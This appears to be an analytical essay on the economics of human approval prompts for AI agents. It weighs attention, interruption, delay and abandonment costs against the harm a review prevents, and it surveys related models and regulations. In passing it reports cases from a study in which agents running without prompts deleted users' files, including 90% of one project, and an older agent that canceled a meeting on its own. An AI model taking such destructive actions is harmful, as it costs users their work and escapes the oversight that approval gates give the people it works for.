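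Sasse's slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list what uses up the budget, including physical and mental effort, delay, and having to restart the main task. The last two are among the losses that an approval gate causes. The effort employees perceive matters more than measurable effort, and it adds up across tasks. Sasse's examples of workarounds include reused passwords, emailed copies of restricted documents, and gadgets that keep a computer's mouse moving so that the screen never locks.

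An agent's prompts compete with every other security task for the limited time users will spend on security. Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a day and already spends 12 on passwords and logins. The remaining eight minutes are enough for about seven approval requests at 65 seconds each. If the company adds a login step that takes four minutes a day, only three or four requests fit, and the employee may start to bypass the agent's prompts even though the agent hasn't changed.

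Those numbers are invented, and 17 interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, or even that it works like a fixed amount. But later studies support the general idea. *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analyzed interviews in which 126 employees gave reasons for breaking security policies, and the main theme was conflict with productive work. University College London described further interviews with about 100 employees at each of two large organizations in its submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. When the official rules were unworkable, employees developed "shadow security", their own compromise between safety and getting the job done.

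Some agent users seem to do this too. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% checked the agent's work after it had finished, and some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands or credentials off-limits. A developer who turns off the prompts and then reads every changed line has postponed the review to a more convenient time. Reviewing later still catches a bad edit but happens too late to prevent the agent from deleting a database.

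### When ignoring the gate is rational

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that each day to follow uses up more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

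Herley's condition for worthwhile advice is

cost < Δ*p* × *H*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of harm and *H* is the harm. For an approval gate, Δ*p* is the chance that an action is harmful times the chance that the reviewer catches it, so this is the same test as *p* × *L* × *c* > *K*.

Herley argues that much advice fails the test because specialists justify it by the worst-case harm rather than the average harm to users. If 1% of users become victims, the worst case is 100 times as bad as the average. Specialists also tend to treat users' time as free. Herley valued one hour from every American internet user at $2.6 billion, based on twice the minimum wage.

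By the earlier estimates, an approval gate passes the test at the start of a session but fails it after 50 prompts. A developer who then switches to bypass mode is behaving as Herley would predict.

Herley also thought that users often understand the real risks better than the specialists do. This is less convincing for agents, because rare damage is hard to learn about from experience. Suppose one command in 100,000 does serious damage and a developer approves 50 a day. Over 250 working days, the chance of meeting no such command is

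(1 − 1/100,000)^12,500 ≈ 88%.

Most developers would therefore finish the year convinced that the prompts were pointless, whether the damage would have been $100 or $1 million. Many have had little more time than that to find out, since 39% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey had used AI assistants for a year or less.

The person who saves time may also differ from the person who bears the loss. Herley noted that banks refunded nearly all online fraud, which gave customers even less reason to be careful. Similarly, granting a broad permission on an employer's systems may be rational for a developer but bad for the company.

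### Why incident reports can't give a rate

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of reports of harm to users' files. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of the reports. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

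In 31 reports, users had to decide whether to allow a command from a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to their files. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is a plausible reading of what users wrote, but the reports have no comparison group of users with fewer or better prompts.

The 80 reports make up 28% of the collection, but that doesn't mean automatic approval causes 28% of the damage. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated harm. Also, when a user reads a prompt and stops a deletion, there is usually nothing to report.

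The collection also can't show how dangerous it is to run an agent without prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without trouble. Suppose, generously, that the other 210 reports all came from sessions with prompts. If sessions without prompts were 10% of the total, they would be 3.4 times as likely as the others to lead to a report. If they were 50%, they would be only 0.4 times as likely. At the 25% that Anthropic reports, the ratio is 1.1, but this offers little reassurance because that share comes from one product in one month, while the reports cover 13 products over two years. People who turned off the protection themselves may also be too embarrassed to post about it.

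### How more prompts can mean less protection

A gate can stop a harmful action only if the action still goes through the gate and the reviewer then refuses it. The protection that a gate delivers is therefore

protection = *g* × *c*,

where *g* is the share of harmful actions that the user still has to approve and *c* is the share of those that the user catches.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode contain 25% of the harmful commands, *g* is at most 75%, and broad standing permissions reduce it further. If *c* is 13.6%, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, the gate stops at most about 10% of harmful commands. Most of the missing protection is due to inattention, since the gate would still stop only 13.6% if nobody used bypass mode.

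Adding prompts can reduce both shares. The table compares three review thresholds for the same team. The numbers are invented, but the catch rates stay within the range that Anthropic's testers showed as their sessions went on.

| Prompts per day | Harmful actions above the threshold | Users who leave prompts on | *g* | *c* | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 17% | 8.1% |
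| 15 | 80% | 85% | 68% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The strictest setting covers every harmful action but provides the least protection. Going from 5 prompts to 15 increases protection because the wider coverage outweighs the loss of users and attention, but going from 15 to 60 cuts it by almost three quarters. Users turning off the prompts and users paying less attention would each have been enough to make the stricter setting worse. With 60 prompts, protection would have been 5% if no user had turned them off, and 7% if attention had stayed at 14%.

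In general, a stricter threshold is worthwhile only if *g* rises by a larger factor than *c* falls. In the last step, *c* falls by a factor of 2.8, and *g* can't rise enough to offset that because it starts at 68% and can't exceed 100%.

A workaround doesn't always reduce protection as much as the fall in *g* suggests. Suppose half of a team catches 10% of harmful commands and the other half approves everything unread, so the team catches 5% on average. If the half that approves everything switches to bypass mode, *g* falls to 50% but *c* rises to 10% among those who remain, and protection is still 5%. But if the careful half switches instead, perhaps because reading every prompt takes them so long, protection falls to zero while the log still contains many human approvals.

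### Bypassing prompts where little can go wrong

Some users turn off prompts because the agent can't damage anything they care about. They run it in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment that they can delete and rebuild. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, a larger share than were more willing when they trusted the tool.

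The arithmetic supports bypassing approval inside a container. Suppose one command in a thousand still does damage, but the damage now means spending ten minutes rebuilding the container instead of losing $10,000. If time is worth a dollar a minute, the expected loss is one cent per command. Even a perfect reviewer would have to answer within 0.6 seconds to prevent more loss than the review costs.

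Skipping prompts also frees these users from watching the agent. Simon Willison writes that Claude Code without prompts "feels like a completely different product" because he can leave it to solve a problem while he does something else. In August 2026, after Anthropic announced its new default, Willison still preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends isolation most strongly for sessions that run unattended or with fewer prompts.

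The 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode can't all be counted as careless. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them ran in isolation, and if nearly all did, then most of them followed good practice.

A container protects only what is outside it, though. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the harm in their reports reached beyond the project, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords, and a well-built container could have prevented much of that. The rest was inside the project, where the agent needs to make changes. Deleting a container also deletes any unsaved work in it, and doesn't take back a password that the agent has already sent somewhere.

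Sandboxes also frustrate users. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, for example because it blocked a test suite, a build or access to a graphics processor. Some products ask the user for permission to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, people who get enough of these prompts turn off the sandbox too.

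## A formula for the cost of one approval request

Whether an approval gate passes the test *p* × *L* × *c* > *K* depends on *K*, the cost of asking. The losses described so far can be added up to give *K*:

*K* = *t* × *v* + *I* + *W* × *D* + *Q* × *T*

Here *t* is the attention time and *v* is the value of an hour of the reviewer's time. *I* is the interruption cost in dollars. *W* is the expected wait for a response, and *D* is the delay cost per hour. *Q* is the probability that the user abandons the task because of the gate, and *T* is what the task was worth to them.

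The sum leaves out the higher model bill after a long pause and the loss when the reviewer refuses a harmless action by mistake. Anyone who has figures for these can add them.

*K* should include both the reviewer's and the user's losses, even if they are different people. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) requires applicants seeking federal grants for road and rail projects to count all costs, regardless of who bears them.

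### Measuring the parts without counting them twice

Attention time and the response wait are the easiest parts to measure, because a product can record when a request appears, when the person opens it and when they answer. The formula requires the mean wait, not the median.

Interruption cost is harder to measure because the agent can't see the work that a prompt interrupts. A company could let a random half of low-risk requests go through without a prompt, then compare how much of their own work users finish in each group. The same experiment would measure *Q* as the difference between the groups in how often users drop tasks, since some drop them even without a gate. If a user who gives up does the job by hand, *T* is the extra time and trouble of doing so, not the full value of the job.

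Double counting is most likely when the user does nothing but wait. If a developer whose time is worth $90 an hour sits idle for ten minutes until a colleague approves a command, the employer loses $15 of working time. An analyst might enter that $15 as attention time, then also set *D* at $90 an hour because "the developer is blocked", and arrive at $30. It's safer to let *D* cover only what people lose because the task finishes later, and to count the idle time once, under the value of time. The U.S. Department of Transportation similarly excludes the driver's wages from its figure for the cost of running a truck, because the value of travel time already includes them.

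The losses from delay and abandonment can overlap too. If a report is useless after noon and the user gives up on it at noon, they have lost the value of one report. Counting that value under both delay and abandonment would double the loss, so the sum of the two should never exceed *T*.

If a request waits 30 minutes and the agent spends 20 of them on other parts of the task, only 10 minutes count as delay.

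### What an hour is worth

Transport economists have priced time for decades, because saving it is a major purpose of new roads and railways. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) values an hour of paid work at what it costs the employer, including payroll taxes and benefits. For the median American worker in 2015, that was $25.40, or 1.46 times the wage of $17.40. If the dollar a minute used so far for a developer's time is a wage, the same ratio puts the employer's cost at about $88 an hour, which the worked example below rounds to $90.

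The Department values personal time at half of hourly household income, partly because people who work fixed hours can't turn 15 saved minutes into pay. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the current federal rate for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour. At that rate, someone at home who spends eight seconds approving a purchase loses about five cents' worth of time.

Waiting gets twice the personal rate, which would be $43.60 an hour. British practice at the time of the 2016 guidance was to use 2.5 times the personal rate. The higher rates reflect the discomfort of standing on a platform, so they may be too high for someone sitting at a desk. The U.S. Department of Transportation also accepts that a passenger who can work on a laptop loses much less than one who can't. By the same logic, waiting should count at the full rate or more if the user has to keep watching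 for an approval request, and at close to zero if they do something equally useful in the meantime.

All these rates come from travelers and are rough even for them. When the Department converted seven European countries' official values for commuting by car to 2008 dollars, they ranged from $6.77 to $18.52 an hour. A company with its own payroll figures should use those instead.

The U.S. Department of Transportation values every minute equally, because it found no persuasive evidence of where a cutoff would lie and any large saving is made up of small ones. Some transport researchers have concluded that small savings may have negligible value, and one objection to counting a few seconds is that nobody can do anything useful with them. But short delays add up when they recur. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), from the Department, gives the example of a railway crossing that holds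 up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each, which costs about $403,000 a year in lost time. Similarly, a developer who answers 50 approval requests a day at eight seconds each spends nearly 28 hours a year on them, worth $2,500 at $90 an hour, before any interruption or delay.

An average also leaves out what users lose by not knowing how long a wait will be. Travelers who can't predict how long a journey will take leave early, and most days they arrive with time to spare. Similarly, a user whose approvals take anywhere from a minute to a day has to start tasks earlier. The Department recognizes this loss but has no standard method for valuing it.

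### What a delay is worth

Product developers use the term "cost of delay" for what an organization loses for each week or month that something is delayed. *Cost-of-Delay* (Goljan, Ritschel and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Donald Reinertsen, who found that a six-month delay can cost a third of a product's lifetime profit, and adapts it for Kessel Run, a US Air Force software organization.

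For some tasks, every week of delay loses the same amount. If an automated process will save an office $1,000 of labor a week, each week without it costs $1,000. For other tasks, delay permanently reduces the benefit, because a rival gets there first or the fashion passes. Delaying a task with an external deadline does no harm until what Goljan and colleagues call the "last responsible moment", after which the harm grows.

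An overnight job is usually of the last kind. Suppose an agent stops at 6:10 p.m. with two hours of work left, and the user approves its request at 8 a.m. The job finishes at 10 a.m. If the user needs it by noon, the wait of almost 14 hours does no harm. If they need it for a 9 a.m. meeting, it is an hour late, and *D* for that hour might be very large.

With a deadline, multiplying the average wait by an hourly rate can therefore give the wrong answer. What matters is how far each wait exceeds the slack, the time the task can lose without finishing late:

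expected delay cost = *D* × E[max(wait − slack, 0)]

where E again stands for the average. Take the earlier example, in which nine requests in ten wait eight seconds and the tenth waits 40 minutes. The average wait is about four minutes, so a task with ten minutes of slack looks safe. But one request in ten makes it 30 minutes late, an average of three minutes per request.

Freight is a useful comparison when there's no obvious deadline. Goods in transit tie up money, so a delay costs their owner interest, and it costs much more if the goods spoil or a factory is waiting for them. Similarly, holding up a $10,000 payment for an hour costs about six cents at 5% annual interest, but if a supplier won't ship until the money arrives, almost all of the cost comes from the late shipment.

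Delay costs also help a busy reviewer decide what to answer first. Goljan and colleagues scored four software features by dividing the weekly saving from each by the weeks it would take to build. Building the highest-scoring features first meant losing $6,456 of savings during the work, compared with about $9,500 for first come, first served. The features were small and the team picked only four, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests it.

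For approvals, the score would be delay cost per minute divided by review time. Suppose one request needs a minute of review and holds up a task that loses 50 cents a minute, while another needs ten minutes and holds up a task that loses a dollar a minute. Answering the quick one first costs $11.50 in total delay, compared with $15.50 for answering the more urgent one first.

### Several agents and one person

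A score like this covers one request at a time. Wang and colleagues show that this can go wrong in their model of several agents questioning one busy person.

In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information and may also have other work to do. In each period it can search its records for the answer, do the other work or wait, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available in each period with some fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. The model adds a charge for each search to the three described earlier, which are for notifying the person, for answering and for every period in which a task is unfinished.

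Delay, notification and answering correspond roughly to the delay, interruption and attention terms in *K*. Abandonment has no counterpart, because a question in the model stays open until the agent withdraws it or the person answers. For an approval gate, the closest equivalent to searching is when the agent looks for a way to proceed that needs no permission, such as using a library that is already installed.

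Repeated failures make further searching less promising. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it's there. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *s*)^*k*).

With *r* = 60% and *s* = 50%, that is 30% for the first search and about 4% for the fifth. An agent with nothing else to do that has already sent its question should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

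chance of success × (answering cost + delay cost per period / availability) > search cost.

Suppose answering costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the person is available half the time. A successful search then saves 3, and the agent should stop searching after five failures. The notification cost doesn't affect when to stop, because the agent has already incurred it, but it does affect when to ask. The agent should ask immediately if a notification costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

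An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because the person's answer can arrive while the agent works, whereas a search would delay that work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single unit of remaining work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. In another, letting agents withdraw questions raises that chance by the same amount but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of friction.

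Their proof that no agent-by-agent ranking is always optimal rests on an example with three tasks.

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person can answer one question per period. If only A and B are waiting, answering A first has a total expected cost of 6.10, against 6.14 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order, with an expected cost of 7.36 for answering B first and 7.65 for answering A first. Any score calculated only from A's and B's own details would rank them the same way both times, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. The order reverses because B and C will probably both need the person, while A can probably find its own answer.

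This matters less for plain permission requests. Wang and colleagues prove that answering the most urgent task first is optimal when no search can help and the agents have no other work. Many approval queues probably come close to meeting those conditions, though in the model every answer takes the same time.

For the general case, they propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. For each pair of tasks, it calculates the extra cost of sharing one person, which is the expected cost when the tasks share a person minus the cost if each had its own. The policy adds these extra costs to the tasks' separate costs and chooses the next step with the lowest total. If only the person can answer and neither agent has other work, the extra cost is the lower delay cost multiplied by the average wait for the person's next free period. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is free half the time, the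 extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2.

*K* should include the cost of delaying other tasks that are waiting for the same reviewer. If one request makes another task wait an extra half hour, and each hour of waiting costs $6, that adds $3 to *K*.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough for a computer to find the best possible policy. The cases varied the amount of other work, how often the person was available, and the cost and reliability of searching. The table shows how far each rule's cost exceeded the minimum.

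| Rule | Average excess cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Each agent counts only its own task's costs | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

Most of the improvement comes from counting a task's own costs. Adding the pairwise prices saved another 1.1% on average in these small cases, and 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. Always asking did worst when the person was rarely available. Its average excess was 60% when the person was available a quarter of the time and 6% when they were always available.

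The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how well searching works. In four-task cases where the availability estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the average excess was still only 0.74%, but the worst case reached 10.3%. The rule that ignores other tasks did slightly better in these cases.

In another test, agents running on a language model chose suppliers for simulated purchases, with a script playing the person. The agents made every choice correctly, so any difference in cost came from when they searched and asked. When the person had limited availability and searches were expensive, using the pairwise prices cut costs by 11.2% on average, but the standard deviation across the ten cases was 27.2%. When searches were equally expensive but the person was always available, using the prices saved nothing.

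None of this involved real people, and the model simplifies how they behave. The person in the model always gives the right answer, and their availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next. Real people tend to come back and answer several questions in one sitting. The charges are also assumptions. In the 864 cases, the charge is 0.1 for a notification, 0.5 for an answer, and between 0.5 and 4 per period for each unfinished task. These values make interruptions almost harmless, which they aren't for the developer in the next example.

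### Two actions, with and without friction

Suppose a coding agent wants to change a settings file. There is a 2% chance that the change is harmful, and repairing it would cost $40, a little under half an hour of the developer's time. The developer would notice the problem half the time, which is generous compared with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command. The benefit of asking is

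2% × $40 × 50% = $0.40.

Reading the request takes eight seconds, which costs $0.20 at $90 an hour. An analyst who counts only attention time would therefore have the agent ask for approval.

But the developer is doing something else. The interruption takes another 60 seconds, close to the 57 seconds in the earlier estimate, and costs $1.50. There is also a 15% chance that the developer is away and the agent waits 30 minutes. The task loses $6 for each hour of delay, or about $1,000 a week around the clock, so the expected delay costs

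15% × 0.5 hours × $6 = $0.45.

The full cost of asking is $2.15, more than five times the benefit, so the agent should make the change without asking. This assumes that nobody abandons the task. A 1% chance of losing a task worth $50 would add 50 cents to the cost.

Now suppose the agent wants to make a change to a live customer database, which has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The harm is less likely, but at the same catch rate the benefit of asking is $25.

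| | Settings file | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a gate | $0.80 | $50 |
| Benefit of asking | $0.40 | $25 |
| Cost of asking, attention only | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Cost of asking, all parts | $2.15 | $2.15 |
| Decision if only attention counts | Ask | Ask |
| Decision if all parts count | Don't ask | Ask |

For the database, friction doesn't change the decision. Even if the 15% of requests made while the developer is away waited 16 hours instead of 30 minutes, asking would cost $16.10, still less than $25. Only a very expensive delay could reverse the decision, such as one costing $400 an hour just before a release.

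The settings-file result doesn't depend on a developer's high pay, since asking would still cost 86 cents at the federal rate of $21.80 an hour for personal time. But it holds only when the developer is busy elsewhere. For someone already watching the agent, the cost of answering falls back to about 20 cents, and the agent should ask.

The break-even point is the expected loss at which the benefit of asking equals its cost, or *K* divided by the catch rate *c*. It is $0.40 if *K* includes only attention and $4.30 if it includes everything. Leaving out friction therefore makes the agent ask when it should act, but only for actions with an expected loss between those two figures. For a possible loss of $40, that range covers actions with a chance of harm between 1% and about 11%, which may include many ordinary edits and commands that can be undone. For a possible loss of $50,000, it covers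 only chances between about one in 125,000 and one in 12,000.

An action with a large possible loss can still fall within the affected range if automatic review has already passed it. If a developer added as little to that review as Anthropic's testers did, asking about the database change would be worth about 28 cents, enough to cover the developer's attention but not the interruption and delay. The testers' rate rests on only six catches, though, and the decision here is very sensitive to that rate. A reviewer who caught 5% of such harm instead of 0.6% would make the request worth $2.50, slightly more than it costs.

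## Whether methods for setting review thresholds count the user's time

Leaving out friction reverses the decision about the settings file, but this matters in practice only if the people who set review thresholds leave it out. Published methods provide some evidence of whether they do, because each method has to specify what penalty, if any, a request carries. Many of these methods come from research on "learning to defer", which trains software to decide which cases to pass to a human expert.

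### What recent models charge for a request

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use one of the simplest rules. Asking costs the human's labor, and acting costs nothing unless the agent is wrong. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − labor cost / error cost.

If an error is four times as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure. This rule counts the time and effort of the person who answers, but not a long wait or the possibility that the user gives up. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

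Anyone who uses the rule could enter the full cost of asking instead. In the settings-file example, an error costs $40. If asking costs only 20 cents of attention, the agent should ask unless it is 99.5% sure. The full cost of $2.15 lowers the cutoff to 94.6%, so an agent that is 98% sure would act rather than ask.

Language models trade off errors against questions even when nobody has told them how much worse an error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions about things like hotel bookings and loan applications, then choose whether to act or ask. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would ask half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, and 92% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. By the formula, GPT-5-mini treats an error as about twice as bad as a question, and Llama 4 Maverick treats it as about 12 times as bad. When the prompt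 set the ratio at four and the model had more room to reason, GPT-5-mini made the better choice under that ratio 87% of the time, up from 65%. This suggests that a model can follow a stated ratio fairly well, but someone still has to work out what the ratio should be.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns penalties to a coding agent's decisions about whether to ask for approval. The penalty for asking is 0 if the action needs a person's approval, and 1 if the action is safe or should be blocked outright. The penalty for letting an action run is 0 if it is safe, 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked. The penalty for asking about a safe action represents annoyance, and it is the same whether the user answers in eight seconds or is away at lunch.

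On Turan's 125 test actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. Turan chose the penalty of 50 for running an action that should be blocked, rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that a lower one would change the result. The mix of actions matters at least as much. Turan deliberately picked hard cases, and 83 of the 125 were too risky to run without review. If only one action in 1,000 should be blocked, and the software can't distinguish it from the safe ones, then under the same penalties asking about everything averages 1 per action, while letting everything run averages 0.05.

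*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of reviews instead of penalizing each one. Its method, DeCCaF, divides suspicious bank-account applications between a model and a team of fraud analysts so as to minimize the cost of wrong decisions. Each analyst can handle a fixed number of applications in a given period, such as a day. The method does not count how long applicants wait for an answer within that period.

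A limit on the number of reviews can select the same requests as a price on each review. Suppose a reviewer has time for 40 requests a day, and the 40th most valuable review prevents an expected loss of $3. Charging $3 per review would select the same 40 requests. But the limit in DeCCaF reflects how many analysts the bank employs, which may have little to do with what applicants lose by waiting.

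Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, do charge for delay. They criticize earlier work on learning to defer for treating the cost of asking as a constant. In their model, each review has a fee, and a growing queue adds a cost for missed service deadlines and customers who leave. A case should go to a person only if the expected cost of leaving it to the software is at least

review fee + extra future cost of a longer queue.

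The second term can easily exceed the first. In the queueing example from earlier, with exponential review times, one extra request lengthens other people's waits by a total of

*ρ* × *S* / (1 − *ρ*)²,

where *ρ* is the reviewer's utilization and *S* is the average review time. For two-minute reviews, that is 4 minutes at 50% utilization, 40 minutes at 80% and 180 minutes at 90%. If each waiting task loses $6 an hour and the reviewer's time is worth $90 an hour, the review itself costs $3. The other users lose 40 cents between them at 50% utilization, $4 at 80% and $18 at 90%. A method with a constant fee would miss that increase.

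### Older models that counted more

Some work from around 2000 focused on the user's attention. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user or go ahead without asking, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted help. Each outcome had a value between 0 and 1.

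| Choice | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Go ahead | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 83%, and go ahead if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else, the two values for asking might fall to 0.8 and 0.5. With the other values unchanged, the program should then ask only between 50% and 60%. Horvitz wanted such values to change with the user's attention, and LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds.

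*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) proposes alerting the user to a message only if the expected cost of seeing it late exceeds the expected cost of interrupting now. If a message loses $6 in value for every hour it goes unread, and the user would have looked in half an hour anyway, an alert saves $3. That justifies an interruption that costs $1.50, but not one that costs $5 because the user is giving a presentation. This rule covers when to deliver an existing message, but an approval gate also needs a rule for whether to ask at all.

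*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes agents, all called Friday, that managed meetings for a research group. In an early version, an agent that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the agents act alone after five minutes without an answer. One agent canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

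The replacement estimated the value of asking as the quality of the person's decision minus the harm from waiting for it, averaged over the possible response times. It also subtracted more for a phone message than for a dialog box on the user's computer. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. At $6 an hour, those waits would cost 50 cents, $6 and $288, so a model that used the same cost for every question would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

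Counting the wait also shows when a time limit makes sense. Suppose delay costs $6 an hour and, however long the agent has already waited, the answer is an hour away on average. Further waiting then always costs $6 on average, so the agent should keep waiting if the user's decision is worth $10 more than its own. A time limit helps if delay becomes more expensive, as it does once people have gathered for a meeting, or if a long silence suggests that the user has left.

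The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues judged its decisions sensible, but the users were about ten people in their own research group.

The table compares what the models charge for.

| Model | Attention | Interruption | Delay | Abandonment | Harm |
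|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Turan | One flat charge for some requests | Same charge | No | No | Yes |
| Alves and colleagues | A limit but no charge | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and Rachev | Yes | No | Yes | Within the delay cost | Yes |
| Horvitz | Within the value of asking | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Horvitz and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
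| Scerri and colleagues | Within the cost of asking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All three older models include a penalty for interrupting the user. Among the recent models in the table, only Turan's comes close, with a penalty for annoyance. This may be because the older work came from people who studied how users interact with software, while learning to defer grew out of classification, where researchers mainly measure accuracy. Other recent work does count time. The models by Wang, Liu and Wang and by Bartolucci and Vivo penalize delay, and Zhou and colleagues count time but not harm.

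### Rules and product documentation

Official guidance starts from the risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that probably excludes most coding and shopping agents. Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require anyone to estimate how long users will wait.

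The article comes closest to weighing the burden of a check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The article doesn't list criteria for that judgment, so lawmakers could either count or ignore the delay from a second check.

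The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers documenting human oversight and examining a system's potential costs, including non-monetary ones. A company could count waiting time among those costs, but the framework doesn't mention it specifically. NIST's 2026 work on agents focuses on security, identity and authorization, according to the National Law Review. Federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, but it excludes agents.

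*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a standard way for banks to describe their agents, and it uses approval times to check whether people really review what the agents propose. A bank may claim that a person approves every important action only if its logs show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Slow approvals are therefore a good sign under this test, which doesn't weigh them against what the customer lost while waiting.

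Developers discuss friction openly but rarely quantify it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trade-off among frequent prompts, sandboxes that take effort to maintain, and running without permission checks. Anthropic also warned that automatic review might slightly affect cost and delay, but gave no figure.

When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it reported that among business customers that had adopted automatic review, users of the feature submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The 54 minutes a day estimated earlier for prompts is 11% of an eight-hour day. Recovering that time would raise output by about 13%, if output rises in proportion to working time. The rest of the increase could come from agents that no longer sit idle, or the developers who chose automatic review may already have been more productive. More pull requests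 also don't necessarily mean more useful work. Still, Anthropic used friction as a reason to change an approval gate.

### Two fields that do count

The US Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies, before they start using a form, to estimate how many hours the public will spend on it. An agency multiplies the number of people by the number of responses from each and the time per response. It then invites public comments and sends the estimate to the White House budget office for approval. The estimates total around ten billion hours a year across the government.

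A company could do the same for its approval gates. If 400 developers each answer 50 requests a day and spend eight seconds on each request, the total is about 11,000 hours a year. At 65 seconds per request, the earlier estimate for developers who are busy with other work, it is about 90,000 hours, equivalent to more than 40 full-time employees. An executive might well notice a total that large, even if they would never notice an eight-second delay.

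Burden hours count the time people spend supplying information, but they still leave out other losses from an approval gate, such as the weeks people may then wait for a decision and the benefits lost by those who give up on the form. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found errors in some of the burden-hour estimates it checked.

Card-fraud screening counts a different loss, the profit merchants lose from false declines. A false decline happens when a bank or merchant refuses a genuine purchase because it looks like fraud. Suppose a fraudulent order costs a merchant $100 and a genuine one earns $20. Refusing an order is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 17%. But if a quarter of wrongly refused customers never come back, and each would have brought in another $80 of profit, a false decline costs $40 on average and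 the threshold rises to 29%.

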